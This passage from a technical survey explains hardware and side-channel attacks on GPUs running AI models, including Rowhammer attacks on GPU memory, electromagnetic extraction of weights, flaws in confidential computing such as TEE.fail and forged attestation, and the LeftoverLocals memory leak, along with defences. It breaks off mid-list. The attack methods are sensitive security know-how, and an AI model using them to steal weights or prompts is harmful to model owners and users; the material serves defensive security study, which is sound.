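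GPUBreach works when customers' programs take turns on a GPU or run together under MPS. Nobody has shown whether it works between MIG instances or with confidential computing enabled. It needs unified virtual memory, so it doesn't work on virtual GPUs where that feature is off.

### What each defence stops

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. Some operators leave ECC off because it uses 6.25 per cent of the memory on GDDR6 cards and slows them by up to 10 per cent. NVIDIA planned another notice for 25 August 2026, when the embargo on GPUThor was to end.

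ECC is still worth enabling, although GPUThor shows that it isn't enough to stop Rowhammer. On the same A6000, ECC increased the attacker's preparation time from about a minute to four days, and the attack on other users' data has worked only with ECC off. A customer who rents a card may have to ask the provider to turn ECC on.

ECC also helps operators notice an attack. Hammering causes many single flips, so a sudden rise in corrected errors is suspicious. However, Lin and colleagues warn that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. Attackers can also use the counter to check whether their hammering has worked, because ordinary programs can read it.

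Stronger codes would correct more flips but need more memory and bandwidth. Newer memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, also corrects errors inside the memory chip. This should make attacks harder, though researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current generation of CPU memory. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can limit the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it. That protects other customers from crashes but doesn't stop a triple flip that the hardware fails to detect.

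The IOMMU protects the host from GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUThor's double-flip route. It is off by default on many systems, so operators should switch it on. It does not protect data on the GPU itself, so weights and keys there remain exposed.

To make the IOMMU effective against GPUBreach, NVIDIA would have to change the driver to treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. The driver could copy each message to a separate area, then check its length and contents before using it. This would block the known route to root, and NVIDIA could deliver it as a software update. However, the driver fails to check GPU data in dozens of places, so the update could easily miss some, and the driver has had other flaws that don't depend on Rowhammer.

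Keeping page tables away from customers' data looks like the best software defence, because it would stop the theft of keys and weights as well as the takeover of the host. All the page-table attacks need a table next to rows that the attacker can access, and the driver decides where to put it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues suggest reserving a separate region for page tables or choosing their locations at random. This wouldn't stop flips in the weights themselves, so GPUHammer would still work.

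The researchers also consider restricting the small memory pages that their attack uses to fill page tables. The attack would then need more memory than most GPUs have, but moving data between the GPU and the host could take up to 256 times as long, a serious drawback for programs that rely on unified virtual memory.

Refresh management in hardware could prevent the flips altogether. The memory controller counts activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time to refresh vulnerable rows when the count gets too high. The GDDR6 standard already includes this feature, and Lin and colleagues suggest it may be one reason they found no flips on GDDR6X. But the extra refreshes also cause delays that programs can measure, and another research group has used these delays in timing attacks on GPUs.

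With per-row activation counting, the memory chip counts how often each row has been activated and refreshes its neighbours before the count reaches a dangerous level, so decoy rows no longer help the attacker. Another defence stores a cryptographic checksum with each page table, which lets the hardware reject a changed entry however many bits have flipped. Both require new hardware, and nobody has yet measured how much they would slow down a GPU. Owners of existing GDDR6 cards therefore have to rely on ECC, the IOMMU and driver updates, or avoid running untrusted programs on the same card as a valuable model.

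## Measurements with physical access: electromagnetic traces

An attacker who can hold a probe or antenna near a chip can record its radio emissions while a model runs, without running a program on the chip. These recordings can be enough to infer the model's weights, which the timing attacks on shared GPUs could not reveal.

Researchers have used electromagnetic traces to recover weights from small NVIDIA boards, but only for the first one or two layers of a network. They have only a proof of concept for attacking a language model on a large graphics card.

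### How emissions depend on the numbers

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves a little electric charge, which produces a magnetic field. Changing many bits at once produces a stronger field. A probe turns the field into a signal that the attacker can record. Here, a trace is the recording of one run of the model.

A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total:

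new total = old total + weight × input

The processor writes the new total over the old one in a register, a small storage slot. The number of bits that flip, called the Hamming distance, depends on the weight. If the attacker knows the input and the old total, the weight is the only unknown.

### Finding a single weight

Suppose the register starts at 0, so the number of flipped bits is the number of ones in the binary product. The attacker knows that the weight is 3, 5 or 9 and runs the calculation with four known inputs. For each candidate weight, the attacker counts the ones in each expected product. For example, a weight of 5 and an input of 3 give 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones.

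| Input | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Ones if the weight is 9 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

The signal rises and falls exactly as expected for a weight of 5. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the correlation is 1 for the candidate 5, 0.5 for 9 and 0 for 3. The attacker concludes that the weight is 5, calculates the new total and moves on to the next weight.

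The rest of the chip also contributes to the signal, so even the right candidate correlates very weakly with it. The attacker records many traces with different inputs until the unrelated activity averages out. Cryptographers developed this technique, correlation analysis, to extract secret keys.

In the example, a weight of 10 would fit as well as 5, because doubling a number only adds a zero to the end of its binary form. Real attacks have similar trouble with the first weight in a sum.

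### BarraCUDA: weights from Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) used correlation analysis on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers with built-in GPUs used in devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink from each board and placed a probe close to the electronics. The attacker must already know the network's structure, and uses a second, identical board to find out when the GPU processes each weight.

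The main tests used a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating-point numbers | 8-bit integers |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered, by the paper's count | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
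| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

On the Nano, Horvath and colleagues also recovered biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its totals. EfficientNet-B0 normally has none in these layers, so they added some to the first layer for the test. They could not recover biases on the Orin Nano, where each is a 32-bit number with too many possible values to try.

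The Orin Nano's deeper layers present a similar problem because one instruction adds four products at once. The attacker would have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion combinations. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the products zero. This worked on a separate test network with a single layer, but in a deeper layer the inputs come from the layers before it and are harder to control.

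The number of parameters recovered is uncertain. The paper's summary gives 9,564 for the Nano, but its text describes extracting one filter, a small group of weights, from each of the two layers. The network also had random weights instead of trained ones.

A later paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with BarraCUDA, gives a better idea of the attack's accuracy. It simulated the Nano experiment and adjusted the noise until its results were consistent with BarraCUDA's. The simulated attack got 86 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer exactly right, and 76 per cent of the 288 in the second. Like BarraCUDA, it calculated each running total from the true earlier weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

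### Kraken: Tensor Cores at close range

Large models do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units, which BarraCUDA did not attack. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network running on an Orin Nano's Tensor Cores.

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group multiply the same weights by different inputs at almost the same time. BarraCUDA predicts the signal from one thread and treats the signals from the others as noise. Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips for 16 results that depend on the same weight, which matches the chip's real activity more closely.

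The Kraken paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the millions BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same kind of board was 300,000, so the improvement is probably smaller than the paper implies. Kraken worked at a clock speed almost 50 per cent higher, though, which makes measurement harder. The researchers also identified one weight after just over 10,000 traces by combining data from three moments in each trace when the GPU used that weight.

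This result is complete for one small layer, but the attacker had to choose the inputs and set three of every four to zero.

### Kraken: a language model from a metre away

The second part of *Kraken* used an RTX 4090, a large consumer graphics card, to run Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The researchers left the card unmodified and placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the GPU, or a metre away with glass in between.

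The traces clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, because each token required a separate pass. Larger batches took visibly longer. Changing a single weight in the first layer also changed the signal, according to a statistical test.

Recovering a weight was much harder. Kraken tested this on three weight matrices, using 2 million traces recorded from a metre away. Each test assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in one calculation, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The paper describes this as a proof of concept that is "not yet practical".

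An attacker without the other seven weights might have to try about 18 trillion combinations for each weight. The attacker would also have to hold the other inputs constant, which is difficult because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers.

The researchers point out that many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. Because the rest of the model is public, a thief would need to extract only the LoRA weights. The experiment did not extract any.

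### From one layer to a whole model

Qaiss and colleagues say nobody has yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, which runs the model outside a data centre. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the NNLeak attack as extracting full models from an AI accelerator, so Qaiss and colleagues' claim probably depends on which models count as realistic.

To find out why whole models are so difficult, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an ideal attacker who knows exactly how many bits flip at each step, with no noise. They counted the traces needed to copy an image-recognition model well enough to match its accuracy, and compared this with stealing a key from AES, a standard encryption method:

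| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights has little effect. Extracting an exact copy is even harder, and 150,000 traces still left some errors in the smallest network's weights.

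One cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three significant decimal digits. Between 512 and 1,024, for example, it can hold only multiples of 0.5. If the running total is 512, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 gives 512.5, so the attacker can't tell which product the chip added. Another cause is that the data becomes less varied in deeper layers, where many inputs are zero, and correlation analysis needs varied inputs to separate the candidates.

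Noise makes both problems worse. The simulated attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0, using 12.24 million traces and noise estimated from BarraCUDA's measurements, recovered only 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.7 per cent of the second layer's. These rates are much lower than the 86 and 76 per cent for random weights, partly because the attacker now had to rely on its own earlier guesses. A better attack might recover more, and even a few recovered layers can reduce the data needed to train a substitute model.

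### Words from a Raspberry Pi

Prompts and answers may be easier to steal than weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while its CPU ran a small version of Llama. They recorded electromagnetic traces of the model's last step before it chooses a word, and trained a classifier on about 1,700 traces for each of 50 words, most of them health-related.

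The classifier identified these words with 97.2 per cent accuracy. A second version estimated the model's internal state and used it to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For words in the training set, it ranked the correct token first in 94.3 per cent of traces. For words outside the training set, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67 per cent of traces but almost never in the top five. An eavesdropper might therefore learn the topic of an answer without being able to read it.

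Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts, and got the key word right 88.7 per cent of the time. But every test prompt asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on ordinary conversations. They fixed the processor's clock speed and had the board signal when the relevant step began. They suggest ways to work without these aids, but didn't test them.

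### Why edge devices are easier targets

A thief can buy a camera, robot or car that contains a model and spend weeks measuring it. They can open the device, feed it known images and buy a second one to practise on, as BarraCUDA requires. Mohammadi and colleagues add that many of these devices have little protection against tampering because manufacturers want to keep them cheap. If every unit contains the same weights, the thief only needs to measure one. Tapping the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory, might be easier than measuring electromagnetic traces.

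An attacker has to get into the data centre and then work unnoticed beside a running server. Neighbouring machines in a dense rack add interference. Removing a heatsink to reach the chip could make the GPU overheat and shut down.

Larger GPU chips are also harder to measure because they have many more processing units working in parallel. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would need several probes to cover them. A model spread over eight GPUs would require measurements on all eight.

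Batching made the attack on the Orin Nano only modestly harder. With 16 inputs at a time, the attack needed up to 500,000 traces, and recording and aligning them took five days instead of two. But the researchers knew all 16 inputs. In a real service, most inputs in a batch come from other users, whose prompts the attacker doesn't know and can't use to predict the signal.

The number of weights is a further obstacle. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would take one graphics card about 800,000 years. The work is easy to divide, but a thousand cards would still need about 800 years. These estimates exclude the extra traces needed for deeper layers.

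### Shielding, noise, random ordering and masking

According to the Kraken paper, metal shielding should stop attacks carried out from a metre away. It protects less against someone who owns the device and can remove the shield. Shielding only the chip may not be enough, because BarraCUDA also worked with the probe beside power-supply components.

Adding electrical noise forces the attacker to record more traces. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulation, copying the small image network took about 5,000 traces without noise, 200,000 with a little noise and 400,000 with noise twice as strong. Noise slows the attack but may not stop an attacker who can keep the device for months.

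The chip can also perform its multiplications in a random order, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight the chip is using at a given moment. If each multiplication can occur in any of nine positions, a prediction for one moment is right only one time in nine. By the usual rule for correlation analysis, the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces, which would extend one day of recording to almost three months. An attacker who combines all nine moments can avoid part of this increase.

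Masking hides a weight by splitting it into random parts that add up to it. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7 in one run, and −2 and 7 in the next. With an input of 3, the chip calculates 36 and −21 in the first run, which add up to the correct product, 15. Neither part alone reveals the weight, so the attacker has to combine the signals from both, which usually takes many more traces.

Masking splits each weight in two, which at least doubles the number of multiplications. It also complicates steps such as replacing negative totals with zero, because neither part alone shows whether the total is negative. BarraCUDA and Kraken suggest masking and random ordering, but neither measured how much these defences would slow a GPU. Alhalawani and colleagues propose similar defences for the Raspberry Pi, also without measurements.

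A change with less overhead is to start each running total at the bias instead of zero. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which increases the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This doesn't work with the 8-bit software on the Orin Nano, which stores biases in a different format.

NVIDIA acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Data-centre operators can do that, but a company that sells robots to the public has to build the protection into the product.

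## Tests of confidential computing for AI workloads

A company that rents GPUs from a data-centre operator normally has to trust the operator with its model weights and its users' prompts, because the operator has physical access to the servers and controls the host's operating system and firmware. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by encrypting the customer's data in hardware while programs are using it, and by letting the customer check remotely which hardware and software will handle the data.

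NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation. It promises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider" on its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*. Researchers have since defeated the protection with a cheap device attached to the server's memory. Some of their attacks on confidential computing need only software.

### How a model reaches a protected GPU

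A GPU can't provide this protection alone. The host's CPU must first create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with a key that the hypervisor can't read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the GPU joins this virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many details that NVIDIA doesn't publish. A typical deployment has six steps:

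1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and blocks the host from the protected part of its memory.
2. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it.
3. The driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. From this secret they derive the keys (44 on an H100) that protect the traffic between them.
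4. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software is running.
5. The customer's key server, which is outside the operator's control, checks both attestations. If they pass, it sends the virtual machine the key to the encrypted weight files.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them in GPU memory.

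Users' encrypted connections can also end inside the virtual machine, so that the operator never handles readable prompts.

The GPU's attestation depends on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with a short fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware. The customer's software compares these fingerprints with reference values from NVIDIA and follows a chain of five certificates to confirm that NVIDIA made the chip. An attacker who extracted a signing key could write a false report that passes these checks.

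### Which memory is encrypted

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the operator can also read. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it.

Weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs them in that form for computation, and Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) add in *CloakLM* that encrypting GPU memory would slow every access. The GPU instead protects this memory with access control, refusing requests from the host.

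| Location of the data | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's own host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Bounce buffer | Data encrypted by software | The same, or no buffer with a compatible CPU |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access-controlled only | Access-controlled only |

The NVLink entries come from NVIDIA's white paper. Jain and colleagues say these links are encrypted on both generations, which seems to be wrong for Hopper.

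Gu and colleagues tested part of the H100's access control by making about 4.2 million reads of its control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do. Confidential mode also disables the performance counters that some attacks on shared GPUs relied on. It doesn't remove a chip's electromagnetic traces, and GPUBreach didn't test its Rowhammer attack against confidential mode.

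Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses its firmware could still read the weights from GPU memory. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because the GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as its processor. Ordinary host memory comes in removable modules. This difference may explain why the published taps have targeted encrypted host memory rather than unencrypted GPU memory.

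CloakLM, a defence proposed by Jain and colleagues, scatters a model's weights across GPU memory in a shuffled order, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. In their tests, it runs at nearly normal speed. But it is meant only to make theft harder, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the operating system or hypervisor beneath the model.

### What the message queues reveal

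Gu and colleagues also examined the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record each message, then looked at the same memory from the host, as a dishonest operator could.

The driver sends commands to the GPU's management processor through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the content of each command, but not the header or the pointers that show which command comes next. An operator can therefore see when the driver sends commands. Long commands take up several places in the queue, and the number of places often reveals the type of command.

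The operator can also change the pointers, which the researchers say could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. They describe this as a partial loss of integrity but don't present a complete attack that uses it.

The operator can learn a little more from timing. Across 4,394 memory transfers, size made little difference between 8 and 256 bytes, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. The operator can also see when the driver orders the GPU to erase memory. The driver signs these orders so that nobody can alter them, but the signals confirming that the GPU has finished are unprotected, so an operator could forge them.

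None of this reveals weights or prompts. Ordinary launches of GPU programs also seem to bypass the management queue, so an operator probably learns less from that queue than a co-tenant learns from timing launches on a shared GPU.

There is more uncertainty about the path that carries the weights and prompts, which NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software manages. Gu and colleagues saw this software fetch keys and call encryption functions. They infer that it encrypts what it should, but they couldn't confirm this for every kind of data.

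The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the commands, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. They reported their findings to NVIDIA but didn't measure how much these changes would slow the GPU.

### Repeated ciphertext and HyperTheft

Encrypted memory can leak information even if nobody breaks the encryption. Current server CPUs use deterministic encryption, in which the encrypted value (the ciphertext) depends only on the original value and its address. Writing the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext.

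Suppose a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one address four times, and an observer sees the ciphertexts K, K, P, K. The observer can tell that the first, second and fourth answers were the same. If the observer also learns that the first answer was "yes", they can work out the other three.

An older Intel design added randomness to prevent this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel switched to the deterministic method to protect up to a terabyte, which is closer to what a server needs.

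In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues stole neural networks that ran on a CPU inside AMD's protected virtual machines. The hypervisor could read a virtual machine's ciphertext at the time, so they could record which writes left the ciphertext unchanged. They trained a separate neural network to turn such a recording into weights for a substitute model.

The substitute does the same task as the original but can have different weights and a different structure. The attacker never sends the victim any inputs. For a task with a yes-or-no answer, one recorded run is enough. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, and the resulting models reached 77 to 97 per cent accuracy.

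HyperTheft is now mostly of historical interest. The models in its tests did classification, such as sorting X-ray images, and numerical prediction. A substitute for one of these models is much easier to make than a copy of a general language model. AMD's Zen 5 processors can also hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and if the model runs on a GPU, its intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the hypervisor can't access. But AMD and Intel still use deterministic encryption, and a person with access to the memory modules can still see the ciphertext.

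### TEE.fail: a tap on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack that uses an interposer. This small circuit board sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the signals between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from secondhand parts for less than $1,000.

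The tap records only one of the server's many memory channels. The researchers therefore used their control of the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to synchronize the victim's program with their recording. An outsider would find it hard to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but the server's operator already has them.

On an Intel server, the researchers targeted the small protected program that holds the machine's attestation key. For each signature, this program picks a new secret number and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match the ciphertext of each chosen entry to its place in the table. With a table of four entries, for example, each match reveals two bits. They needed to record only one signature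 to recover the whole secret number, from which an attacker can calculate the signing key with simple arithmetic.

The server was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says that the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements and that Intel's verification accepted it at the highest level.

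Chuang and colleagues also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server that had ciphertext hiding enabled. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code is designed to take the same time for every key, but this doesn't hide repeated ciphertext. The experiment exposed a customer's keys but not the key that AMD's processor uses for attestation.

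Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected by the attack. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked on third-generation Xeons with older DDR4 memory. Wiretap only observed memory traffic. Battering RAM used "dynamic memory aliasing", according to its full title in the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). This technique makes two addresses lead to the same memory.

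Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so current processors will remain vulnerable to this kind of tap.

### What a forged attestation would mean for a GPU workload

A company may send encrypted weights to a rented server and withhold the decryption key until the attestations pass. An operator who has extracted an Intel attestation key can sign a false report describing a genuine confidential virtual machine with the expected software, while the program that receives the decryption key runs in ordinary memory.

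The key server also requires a GPU report. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could take one from a genuine GPU in a different computer and present it as coming from their own machine. The report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not that this GPU is doing the customer's work. The customer relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that, and if the CPU report is false, the customer can no longer be sure that the software is trustworthy.

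The researchers tested the attack on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran two applications without any protection, a programming notebook and a web interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't extract the GPU's own key or read a protected GPU's memory.

For a thief, this is far more efficient than inferring weights from a side channel, because the key server itself sends the key needed to decrypt the whole model. Prompts would be exposed too if users' software relies on the same attestation before sending them.

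An attacker can tap a different server from the one the customer rents, because a stolen key can sign reports on any CPU. For example, the attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key elsewhere. Networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation are the most exposed.

Customers can respond by accepting attestations only from particular CPUs, or from machines that a cloud company confirms are in its buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. The checks exclude servers that strangers run at home, but they don't protect against an attacker who operates the approved building.

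### A software attack on AMD's attestation secret

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that extracts, without a tap, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack first exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run the attacker's code on the processor's built-in security chip. It then exploits weak access controls to read the secret from the fuses that store it.

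AMD's attestation keys depend on both this secret and the firmware version. An attacker with the secret can presumably produce keys for newer firmware than the machine has. A customer could then receive a valid report showing updated firmware from a compromised machine.

Milan is an older generation of AMD processors, and the result doesn't show that newer ones have the same flaws. But NVIDIA requires only that an AMD host support SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP, which Milan has, so some customers may be using protected GPUs on Milan hosts. Refusing attestations from Milan processors would be the simplest precaution, but it would exclude those machines.

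### Recovering weights from activation functions

The operator's software can also learn secrets by observing which parts of memory a protected program uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The operating system can't read the program's memory, but it manages the page table. It can interrupt the program after every instruction and record which pages the program used.

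A neural network passes each weighted sum of inputs to an activation function. Many of these functions calculate an exponential, and standard mathematics libraries use different instructions for very large, very small and ordinary numbers. The page record shows which instructions ran, and therefore roughly how large the sum was.

A simplified example shows how this reveals a weight. Suppose the library changes its method when the total passes 10, and again when it passes 90. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero and varies the remaining one:

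- The method changes at an input of 16, so weight × 16 + bias = 10.
- It changes again at an input of 176, so weight × 176 + bias = 90.

Raising the input by 160 raised the total by 80, so the weight is 0.5. The bias must then be 2. The attacker can find each change quickly with a binary search.

The researchers attacked a network with 11 inputs. After an initial calibration, they recovered every first-layer weight and bias with about 20 queries each and an average error of less than 1 per cent. With 55 queries, the values were correct to more than five decimal places. Earlier attacks that relied only on a model's outputs needed around 100 queries per parameter and access to the output probabilities.

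The result is very accurate, but the network was very small. The attacker had full control of the operating system, knew the network's structure and could choose its inputs. The researchers recovered weights in deeper layers only under certain conditions. As with the electromagnetic attacks, an attacker would have less control over the inputs to a language model. If the model runs on a GPU, its activation functions run there too, so the host's page table doesn't record them.

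The defence is to write functions that follow the same steps for every input, as developers of encryption libraries already do. Intel leaves this defence to the developers of protected programs. Spielman and colleagues found that functions whose steps depend on the input are common in popular machine-learning software, so most developers would have to replace code they didn't write.

### Prompts are exposed on the host

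Prompts may be easier to steal this way than weights, because the host usually splits the text into tokens before the GPU receives it. The host does this by looking up pieces of the text in a table, and which entries it reads depends on what the user wrote.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied what a host can observe about programs in Intel's TDX virtual machines. In one test, the host reliably reconstructed each user's prompt from a single recording of memory accesses. Encrypting the GPU's memory or the traffic to the GPU wouldn't prevent this, because the leak occurs before the prompt reaches the GPU.

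One defence is oblivious RAM, which accesses memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the data. It requires extra memory accesses, but splitting text into tokens is a small part of a language model's work, so the delay may be acceptable. Hornetz and colleagues note that most deployments exclude such side channels from their threat models. This leaves application developers responsible for preventing the leaks, though they mostly lack tools to find them.

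### The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks

Intel said the TEE.fail research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to mitigate TEE.fail because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Its August 2025 white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but covers basic ones, and one stated goal is to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of host memory to the CPU vendors, who don't promise to stop interposers. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could reasonably expect host memory to be protected from interposers, though no vendor provides that protection.

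Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who trusts the operator as a company but worries about hackers, other customers or an employee who logs in remotely, because none of them can normally attach a device to the server. Confidential computing stops them from simply copying the virtual machine's memory, although a hacker who controls the host could still try the software attacks.

Confidential computing that relies on the data centre's physical security doesn't suit a customer who distrusts the operator. The operator owns the building and the servers, employs the technicians and can take as long as it needs to tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues also criticise this mismatch, noting that manufacturers designed the technology for data centres with trustworthy physical security, but many applications use it specifically to avoid trusting the operator. They say users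 must make sure they trust their cloud.

Even so, confidential computing makes theft harder for a dishonest operator, who could otherwise copy a customer's weights with ordinary software and leave little evidence. The operator instead needs a suitable side channel, a flaw such as the one in AMD's Milan processors, or someone to install a physical tap. A large cloud company would risk its reputation if an employee reported the theft, while a small company renting out a few GPUs has less to lose. A customer with very valuable weights therefore still needs some control over the building, through its own staff or independent inspections, for example.

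### What confidential computing costs

NVIDIA tells developers that they don't have to choose between performance and security. Jain and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, but they don't say which models or GPUs that range covers. Both have a stake in how large the delay is, since NVIDIA sells the technology and Jain and colleagues propose an addition to it.

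The slowdown from confidential computing probably varies a great deal with how a model is used. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says the delay seems to come mainly from encrypted communication between the virtual machine and the GPU. Inside the GPU, the model works on unencrypted data.

If the weights stay in GPU memory, even a long answer requires sending only a few kilobytes of text back to the user, whereas loading a 140-gigabyte model moves the whole model through the bounce buffer. Services that often switch models or move KV caches to host memory should therefore slow down more than those that keep everything on the GPU.

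Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting data as it crosses the PCIe link, if the CPU, firmware and driver support this. NVIDIA says this is faster, but its white paper gives no measurements. Gu and colleagues cite six research projects that try to speed up NVIDIA's confidential computing, which suggests that the delay is large enough to matter. According to Jain and colleagues, the delay is one reason most models still run without confidential computing.

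## Flaws found in shipped products: leftover memory, drivers and firmware

Without confidential computing, a model's secrets depend on ordinary GPUs, drivers and firmware working correctly. Manufacturers' security bulletins describe many failures in products already sold, and some of the mistakes were much simpler than the laboratory attacks. In the best-known case, several manufacturers' GPUs failed to erase one program's data before running the next.

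Bulletins usually score each flaw from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm that would do, but not whether anyone has tried to exploit it.

### LeftoverLocals: reading another user's answers

A GPU has many small blocks of fast memory, called local memory, where programs keep numbers they need repeatedly. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, showed that some GPUs left these numbers in place after a program finished. The next program could copy them without special privileges, even if it belonged to another user, and its code could be shorter than ten lines.

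The researchers, both at the security company Trail of Bits, tested for the flaw with two programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with the number 123. The other read local memory without writing to it first, and if it found that number, the GPU was leaking.

The Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card from AMD, has 84 memory blocks of 64 kilobytes each, so an attacker could copy about 5.5 megabytes at a time. The language model in the experiment had 33 layers, and the attacker could copy the data left over from each one, for a total of 181 megabytes per query.

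Sorensen and Khlaaf used these leftovers to read another user's conversation with the model. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker identifies the model. A query leaves behind about 80 megabytes of weights, which is only a small part of the model but enough to recognise it if it is public. The attacker can then download the rest.
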